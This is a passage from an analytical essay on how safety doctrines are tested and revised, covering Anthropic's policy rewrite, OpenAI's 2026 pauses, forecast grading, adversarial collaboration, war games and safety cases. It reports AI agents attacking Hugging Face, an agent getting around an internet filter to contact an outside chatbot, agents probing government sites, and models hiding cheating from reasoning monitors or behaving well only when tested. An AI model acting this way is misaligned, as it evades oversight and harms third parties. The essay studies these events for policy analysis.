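His most important argument is about honesty. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, a major sacrifice with, in his view, little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure before the company made one.

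The pressure from a severe penalty for reaching a threshold makes a company's reassurances less informative, even if nobody lies. Suppose a company announces that its model is below a threshold 95% of the time when the model is below it and 20% of the time when the model is not. An observer who was 50% confident that the model was below the threshold should become 83% confident after the announcement. If pressure raises the 20% to 60%, the observer should become only 61% confident.

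Karnofsky also thinks a pause would have failed to persuade anyone. While the evidence remained ambiguous, outsiders would have thought Anthropic was raising a false alarm, and some companies close behind would have treated the pause as an opportunity. In February 2026 Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from theft by a state in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, since people work harder towards goals they might reach.

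Williams and Freund first disliked the new policy but came to see it as the best of three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and then used the escape clause, which would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. The third option was to drop the pledge openly. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, so they believed less had been lost than other critics did.

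They still object that a pause would have alarmed the public far more than a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead, and that other companies might cite Anthropic's example when weakening their own policies. They also object that Anthropic still assesses itself, because the policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information. Removing the penalty for bad news is one way to get more honest reports. Another would have been to let outsiders decide whether a model had reached a threshold, though Anthropic says no well-established organisation yet does this work.

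### Was it a broken promise?

Critics accept that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise it, but they object that the company let people believe it was binding. Zvi Mowshowitz collects many of their complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it.

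Hubinger says he was only explaining where the limits lay, and had not promised that they would never move. But Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks the original text and many employees' statements made the commitments look much firmer than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement", including his own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and argued that stopping would not help anyone if competitors went ahead.

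The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the policy later. The two sides disagree mainly about how much to trust the company's other statements of intent now.

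On that question the critics have a strong argument. Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 requirements at reasonable cost, but a company that meant to keep only its inexpensive promises would have met them too. The first real test would have been a very expensive requirement, and Anthropic changed the policy before it faced one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called the policy empty from the start, can fairly claim that events went as he expected. Hubinger had seen a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause, but by April 2026 a prediction market on such a pause had fallen to about 0%.

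### Did evidence about risk drive Anthropic's revisions?

Some of the earlier changes came from experience with testing. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made teams put frequency ahead of quality. Anthropic had also missed the three-month deadline once, by three days. The change made the policy easier to follow, but the concern about quality was plausible and would have applied even if the tests had been free.

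Anthropic's May 2025 revision is harder to judge. When the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month, it also stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that people trying to build weapons were more likely to jailbreak a model than to get one stolen by an employee. This is a legitimate argument about risk, but it did not depend on any new discovery. Karnofsky has since written that defending against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available, so the deadline explains the timing of the revision better than evidence does.

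Anthropic gives three reasons for version 3 of its policy: ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that one company could hardly provide alone. It cites a RAND report which found that the strongest level of protection against theft was not yet possible. None of these reasons is evidence that the models are less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. The ambiguous tests are evidence that its testing cannot settle the question, and the other two reasons concern politics and the difficulty of providing the safeguards.

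Competition mattered mainly as a future risk. Anthropic's central argument is that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, but version 3.4 of its policy says that this situation "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky describes the rewrite chiefly as a correction of design flaws, and says that neither a rise in current risk nor a sudden loss of faith in regulation prompted it. On the available evidence, Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because it expected to reach thresholds whose requirements it was unwilling or unable to meet. It did learn something, but more about the limits of its own policy than about the danger of its models.

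In Lakatos's terms, Anthropic kept the core belief that a careful developer can manage the risks. It gave up two supporting assumptions: that tests would show when a model had become dangerous, and that a single company could bind itself to strong safeguards. Karnofsky claims that achievable goals will produce more safety work, which makes the revision testable.

Early results are consistent with his claim. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched the unusual security projects it had promised. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before its target date. It had compared the system with the outsiders it rewards for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of reaching this goal, so the goal was not trivial. But if the new goals are soft, we would also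 expect the company to meet most of them. A goal that conflicted with an important product launch would be a better test.

### OpenAI's changes after Hugging Face

OpenAI changed its practices in response to events. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped several kinds of work:

- On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level in its own safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.
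- On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, for models meant for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.
- In late September it paused all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

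Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

These decisions followed evidence about risk much more closely than Anthropic's rewriting did. Each time, OpenAI acted within days or weeks of learning something about what its models could do or had done. Public embarrassment surely mattered in August, since the victim of the attack had already disclosed it, but it explains less of the September pause, because OpenAI itself reported the filter incident. Cost does not explain why OpenAI paused, because stopping was expensive, but it may have kept the pauses short. OpenAI began to release Astra to selected customers on 3 September, two days after it classified the model as Critical for hacking, although it restricted access to the most dangerous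 abilities.

OpenAI has also called for safety cases before major training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Under an if-then commitment, a developer can continue until it decides that a model has reached a threshold, so it may be able to proceed while the evidence is unclear. If it needed a convincing safety case first, it could not begin until that uncertainty was resolved well enough to make the case. That requirement would have been much harder to satisfy in Anthropic's zone of ambiguity. In September OpenAI also asked for mandatory national rules, which would put the burden on its competitors too. Such rules may be good policy, but they are much easier for a company to ask for than a rule that binds only itself.

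### When a model's written reasoning tells less

OpenAI has also reported that reading its models' written reasoning had become a less reliable way to check on them. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. A developer can have people or another AI system read these steps for signs of cheating, and investigators can use them later to work out why a model behaved as it did, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face attack.

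This works only if the notes show the reasoning that matters. A model may be able to plan something without writing it down, or may write an innocent explanation for it. Training can make this worse. If developers penalise a model whenever its notes mention cheating, it may learn to leave the cheating out of its notes rather than to stop.

Suppose monitors recognise 90% of the harmful plans that appear in the notes. If 95% of all harmful plans appear there, the monitors catch about 86% of the total. If only half do, the monitors catch 45%, even though they read the notes as well as before. Alarms would fall by nearly half, and a careless observer might think the model had become safer.

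OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to publicise a weakness in its own safeguards, which makes the report more believable. Such evidence ought to change a safety policy because it directly undermines one of the policy's assumptions. A developer whose safety case relied on the model's written reasoning would need a replacement, such as tighter limits on what the model can access or better ways to examine its internal workings.

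### Pausing without a pledge

Anthropic also slowed down after dropping its pledge. In August 2026 it halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In November it paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It planned to use the extra six weeks to move staff to safety work and better protect its model weights. It also planned to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research future ones.

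Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the six-week delay a proactive step and said no particular safety or security risk had caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says Anthropic's recent actions demonstrate principles he wants Congress to enact, including limits on the speed of AI development. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks companies must slow down. The delay was therefore partly political, though wider concern after the Hugging Face attack clearly contributed. Anthropic also had commercial reasons not to delay. Amodei described the delays as costly, and he announced the pause 11 days after the company's shares began trading.

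These pauses show that a company can stop some of its work without a binding pledge. They also weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a single company to pause. Karnofsky made the narrower prediction that a leading company was unlikely to slow down significantly because of a policy of this type, and Anthropic's delays did not come from one. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August are closer to a counterexample, since they were tied to a level in its policy, but OpenAI lifted enough of them to release the model within a month.

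The pauses do not show that the pledge was unnecessary. They lasted weeks or months, while the old policy might have required Anthropic to stop for years. The companies chose when to pause and can choose when to resume. Several of the pauses also came after models had already misbehaved, whereas the thresholds were supposed to trigger safeguards before any harm. If the old pledge had still been in force in 2026, Anthropic might have paused earlier and for longer, or it might have used the escape clause.

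Other voluntary promises have had mixed results. In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI soon promised the same. Amodei says Anthropic's evaluators have started, but Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic has also set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

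In April 2026 Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would keep releasing models almost regardless of the risk. Unusually, he also named the evidence that would change his mind. He would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. He did not define "extended", so he and Anthropic could still disagree about whether a six-week pause is long enough.

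## How could a doctrine be tested and given up?

A doctrine can be tested only if its supporters and critics agree beforehand on what evidence would count for or against it. Mowshowitz came close to this with his promise about a costly pause at Anthropic, but one undefined word left room for argument. Forecasters, war-gamers and safety engineers have developed ways to settle such details in advance, and some of these methods now have a track record.

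### Grading forecasts

The simplest method is to write down what a doctrine predicts and later compare it with what happened. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then reach superintelligence during 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said they had been so specific because a detailed scenario gives people hypotheses to check, even if any particular one is unlikely and vague statements are more likely to come true.

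In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, were well behind. The scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%.

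The figure of 65% depends on choices the graders made afterwards. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category so that these wouldn't dominate the result. A plain average would have given 75%. The group had also published a graph with an error. The length of the coding tasks that AI can complete had grown at 66% of the pace predicted in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central forecast from the group's own model. When it wrote the scenario, the group had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research, which led to a low score. After a critic cited that score on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders replied that it came mostly from revising this starting estimate.

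Some of the apparent slowness may reflect faulty tests. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

The graders disclosed their own choices, so readers can redo the calculations. They concluded that at 65% of the original pace, the move from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and that slower growth in computing power and staff would push it back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In Lakatos's terms, they changed a supporting assumption and kept the core belief, which is reasonable because the new dates can also turn out to be wrong. The grades are much weaker evidence on whether superintelligence would be dangerous.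 A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes seriously wrong.

Predictions are easier to grade when their terms are clearly defined. *2025 in AI predictions* rated Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year "mostly false", but noted that AI's uneven abilities made this hard to evaluate. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet on human-level AI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could, and the paper rated that prediction simply "false".

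The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has graded forecasts on a larger scale. In 2022 it brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated how well AI would do on three benchmarks and how soon it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

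For each of the four outcomes, the experts' probability was two to four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of how fast AI improves if the outcomes were independent. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four, so the real figure must be much lower. The experts were also no more accurate than the superforecasters across all 38 questions, partly because they were too optimistic about green technology. People's accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to their views on existential risk. Predicting the Olympiad result is some reason to trust a person's forecast of the next benchmark, but not yet their forecast of extinction.

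The underestimates continued in late 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader objected that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had solved only one each, but these included three different problems, so the new model's five added only two that AI hadn't already solved.

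A benchmark can also fail to separate the views that people most want to test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone may expect human-level AI to take longer because she expects slower gains on benchmarks or because she thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of real work. It gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company whose founders wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Both could predict next year's scores correctly and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive.

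### Opponents who design the test together

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues define adversarial collaboration as a method in which people on opposite sides of a dispute jointly design a test that should decide it. Neither side can then complain that the other chose the test.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31. Both groups read, debated, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe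 from AI by 2100.

The sceptics' median estimate of that chance was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The worried experts' median fell from 25% to 20%, partly because of outside events. Of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would show by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

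An unlikely event could change someone's estimate by much more than the average. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried person who starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happened, her estimate would fall to about 6%, and if it did not, her estimate would rise to about 30%. Her expected estimate stays at 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), because if she expected the evidence to lower it on average, she should lower it now.

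Misunderstanding does not explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about how fast the world can change and how far to trust arguments with many steps, and no event before 2030 is likely to settle either question. In the 2022 tournament, an earlier and longer attempt, four months of discussion also moved neither side materially, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

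The sample was only 22 people, and the worried experts came through the project's funder and the effective altruism movement, so other participants might have changed their views more. The method also works better on questions that researchers can measure now. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies of political beliefs, with 6,181 people, in which opponents tested three rival hypotheses about whether ideology affects how people respond to evidence. They could run the tests because they could show people evidence and record what happened to their beliefs, but nobody can run a comparable test of an extinction.

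In the AI collaboration, the sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the worried experts cared more about progress in controlling AI. A developer that wants to persuade both groups therefore needs both kinds of evidence. For members of each group, one of the most informative events would be their own peers changing their minds, which may explain why a doctrine can hold for years and then lose its supporters quickly.

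### War games with many players

War games let researchers observe decisions that no government would make for the sake of an experiment. The Sigma games on Vietnam were right about the bombing. But Jacquelyn Schneider, a historian of the games, warned against calling a game good because it predicted the future, according to the Hoover Institution (2024). A single game may be right by luck. She values games more for what they reveal about players' reasoning and beliefs.

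A game gives firmer results when researchers repeat it with different players and change one thing at a time. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) ran the same crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams, in Norway, Thailand, Argentina and elsewhere. Each team led a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equal rival. Some teams learned that they could hack the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that the rival could hack theirs, some learned both, and some learned neither.

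The researchers stated beforehand what three rival theories implied. If vulnerability frightens governments into striking first, teams that feared being hacked should use nuclear weapons most. If uncertainty makes governments cautious, those teams should use them least. If overconfidence is the danger, the teams that could hack the rival should be the most aggressive.

In the more intense of two scenarios, 21% of the teams that could hack their rival but could not be hacked themselves used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of the teams that could both hack and be hacked. No team without the hacking tool did. If the four groups were about the same size, those percentages represent only about nine teams, but the chance that all nine would have the tool by coincidence is about 1 in 500. The result counts against the popular view that fear of being hacked leads directly to a first strike. Fear instead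 led some vulnerable teams to give junior commanders authority to launch, or to hand the decision to a machine, which could cause an accidental war.

The teams responded to a written scenario, with no live opponent. This made the games easy to compare but removed the exchange of moves in which real crises escalate. Most players were American, and none had anything at stake. The experiment didn't end the debate either. Three years later, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) still found the theories in this field full of contradictory assumptions.

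### Language models as players

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes, and no model ever chose to give way.

These figures, which a critic of deterrence might welcome, depended on how Payne set up the crisis. Against the other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of its games with a deadline. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 won 100% of its open-ended games and 33% of those with a deadline. Presentation also affected whether models would answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused when researchers asked them directly about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine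 chose a move when the same decision appeared in a board game.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same US-China crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three older OpenAI models. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did. But telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. A deterrence planner needs to know how different leaders would respond to the same threat, and these models could not help with that. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to compare them with people again.

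Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide data about models, not people. Models learn from published strategy, most of which concerns threats and resolve, and from official statements that exaggerate governments' willingness to use nuclear weapons. If so, a model's behaviour is poor evidence for or against deterrence, because the model has learned from the doctrine's own literature. The games become directly relevant if governments start taking advice from models. Until then, they would use models to prepare scenarios for human games and analyse the transcripts.

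### Listing the ways an argument could fail

Doctrines usually survive failure because their defenders can blame a supporting assumption that nobody had mentioned. When engineers write a safety case, they can expose such assumptions by also listing its defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

Suppose a developer argues that its agents cannot leave their sandbox, citing 1,000 test runs without an escape. One defeater challenges the claim itself, because another model has already escaped from the same sandbox. A second challenges the evidence, because the logs may miss some network traffic. A third challenges the step from evidence to claim, because the agents may have recognised the tests and behaved well for that reason. The developer has to answer each defeater or admit it remains open. Even if it answers all three, 1,000 clean runs are compatible with an escape rate of up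 to 0.3%. At that upper limit, three or four of 1,200 agents would escape.

If the developer keeps checking the list after release, a defeater that comes true can automatically suspend permission to operate. But people tend to list the objections they can already answer, and a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for three decades. Paying outsiders to find defeaters would make such omissions less likely, since they would have a reason to look for objections the developer would prefer to miss.

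Reviews like Haddon-Cave's show which assumption failed, which a count of accidents cannot do. They work best when investigators are independent of the people they investigate, can see the records and can publish what they find. The Israeli army's inquiries lacked that independence, and METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI. Governments and companies could agree on the terms of access before an incident, when nobody yet knows whom the findings will embarrass.

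Inquiries, like the case studies of failed deterrence, begin with a failure, so they cannot show how often similar warnings are not followed by one. An investigator could find this out by examining a few ordinary months in the same way.

### A worked example

A doctrine's holders still have to decide how much each observation from these methods should change their confidence. Suppose a regulator is 60% confident in the optimists' doctrine, that AI developers find and fix serious problems in time, and 40% confident in a rival view, that developers usually learn of serious problems from the people harmed. The two sides agree to test these views by whether the developer is the first to notice the next serious incident. The optimists put the chance of that at 80%, and their rivals put it at 30%.

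If the developer notices first, the regulator's confidence in the doctrine rises to 80%. If the victim notices first, the doctrine had given that result a 20% chance and its rival 70%, so

confidence = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.40 = 30%

A second failure, at another company and for unrelated reasons, lowers it again:

confidence = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.55 ≈ 11%

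Suppose nobody wrote down the 80%. After the first failure, the optimists explain that detection is difficult and that they had expected developers to notice first only 30% of the time. Both views then gave the failure a 70% chance, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the regulator's confidence stays at 60%. If the optimists instead claim to have expected 50%, confidence still falls only to about 52%. They may be sincere, since people who know how something turned out often misremember what they expected.

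Recording the forecast first prevents this escape. It also discourages the optimists from being too cautious, because they would have earned no credit for a recorded forecast of 30% if the developer had noticed first.

The rival view needs a recorded forecast too. Knopf advises deterrence planners to use several accounts of how an adversary decides, including ones based on its internal politics and its fear of losses, because none is reliable enough alone. Planners could use each account to estimate a separate probability for the same event.

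### When to give up

Confidence alone does not settle what to do. The regulator also has to weigh the cost of each mistake. Let D be the cost of dropping the doctrine if it is right, K the cost of keeping it if it is wrong, and p the regulator's confidence in it. Keeping it is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × K, or p > K / (K + D)

If dropping a right doctrine does 3 units of harm and keeping a wrong one does 2, the regulator should drop the doctrine when the probability that it is right falls below 40%. The regulator should therefore keep it at 60% and drop it after the first failure, when the probability is 30%. The threshold would change if the harms were different.

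| Cost of dropping it if right | Cost of keeping it if wrong | Keep it only above | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 40% | Drop it after the first failure |
| 12 | 2 | 14% | Drop it after the second failure |
| 100 | 2 | 2% | Drop it after the fourth failure |
| 3 | 12 | 80% | Not rely on it at 60% in the first place |

The third row resembles how supporters of nuclear deterrence see their doctrine. If giving it up could lead to a nuclear war, they can rationally keep it even when they think it is probably wrong. The same reasoning can protect any doctrine if its holders may choose the costs after seeing the evidence. Critics of deterrence think that threats themselves could cause the war, which would make K enormous too. Both sides therefore have to record their cost estimates along with their forecasts.

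Waiting for a second test is sometimes better than deciding now. With the original stakes and confidence at 30%, dropping the doctrine now has an expected loss of 0.3 × 3, or 0.9. If the regulator could see the second result before deciding, the expected loss would fall to 0.6, because a success would raise confidence to 53% and justify keeping the doctrine. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay itself adds less than 0.3 to the expected loss. It usually isn't worthwhile where one more failure could kill thousands of people.

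### The price of being open to revision

The regulator in the example can change its mind freely because nobody's behaviour depends on its view staying the same. Deterrent threats and safety promises are harder to revise, since they work partly because others believe they will not change.

In the earlier example of the border province, the rival does not invade as long as it puts the chance of retaliation above 20%. Suppose it puts that chance at 25%, and the defender then announces a review of its doctrine. If the rival thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the review will end the threat to retaliate, its estimate falls to about 19%, so announcing the review has weakened the deterrent enough to make invasion worthwhile.

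A safety promise loses force in a similar way. Engineers are less likely to spend a year on a safeguard if they expect managers to drop the requirement, and competitors who expect the same have less reason to hold back. Critics of Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge now trust its other promises less.

In deterrence, a rival gains when a defender withdraws a threat, so it will try to make that happen. When an AI developer strengthens a safety promise, the public gains, so the developer can tighten its rules at any time without losing trust. It could also promise to loosen them only after several months' notice and an outside review. The objection is that companies would then promise less, or would keep paying for useless safeguards because removing them was too much trouble.

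### Four remedies and their problems

An abandonment condition is an observation that a doctrine's holders agree in advance would make them drop it. After the 2021 war in Gaza, for example, Israel's ministers could have agreed to stop treating Hamas as deterred and to station more troops on the border if attacks from Gaza grew heavier over the next few years. A good condition also specifies which belief they would give up. In 2013, when Syria's government had probably used chemical weapons despite an American warning, Knopf asked whether the regime was impossible to deter or whether Washington had failed to make its threat credible. The first explanation would count against threatening such a regime at all, while the second would count only against how Washington had made the threat.

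The main objection to setting a condition for giving up a doctrine is that an opponent who knows the condition can exploit it. Hamas could have kept its attacks light until it was ready to invade, and a state that wanted a threat withdrawn could stage the event that would trigger the withdrawal. A government could share the condition only with a parliamentary committee, but then the public could not hold ministers to it. Those who hold a doctrine can also redefine the condition when it is close to being met, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research.

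A doctrine with an expiry date lapses unless its holders renew it, so they have to defend it even if nothing has gone wrong. Expiry dates suit doctrines whose evidence comes slowly. But a rival may wait for the date, and renewal can become automatic. In 2001 the US Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. For a deterrent threat, it would be safer to let the military plan expire while the promise to defend an ally continues.

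Outside judges could decide whether a condition has been met, so that the decision isn't left to people whose careers depend on it. Outsiders do catch mistakes, as when readers found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute had framed a survey question and it revised its report, according to the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. But someone has to appoint the judges, and the dispute over who should do so has by itself delayed Israel's inquiry for years. Judges of a nuclear or AI doctrine would also need secret information, which the organisation under review usually controls, and a government bound by their ruling would have given unelected people power over its defence.

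Leaders can also revise a doctrine privately without changing their public position. Panda and Reddie note that officials already question the limits of nuclear threats in private, while their public statements overstate their resolve. Robert McNamara wrote in 1983 that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and that he believed they had agreed. Throughout this period, NATO's public doctrine relied on the threat of first use. If he was right, the threat may have deterred Moscow with little risk that a president would carry it out.

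This remedy preserves a threat better than the others, but it also deceives the most people. Allies planned their defence around a promise that two presidents may not have meant to keep, and officers trained to carry out orders that might never have come. Critics could not test the private doctrine because they did not know it existed. A leak would also do more damage than an open revision, since it would cast doubt on every other threat. The case for this remedy is even weaker for an AI company, which would be deceiving its own staff, its customers and the regulators who rely on its word, the same people its safety promises are supposed to protect.
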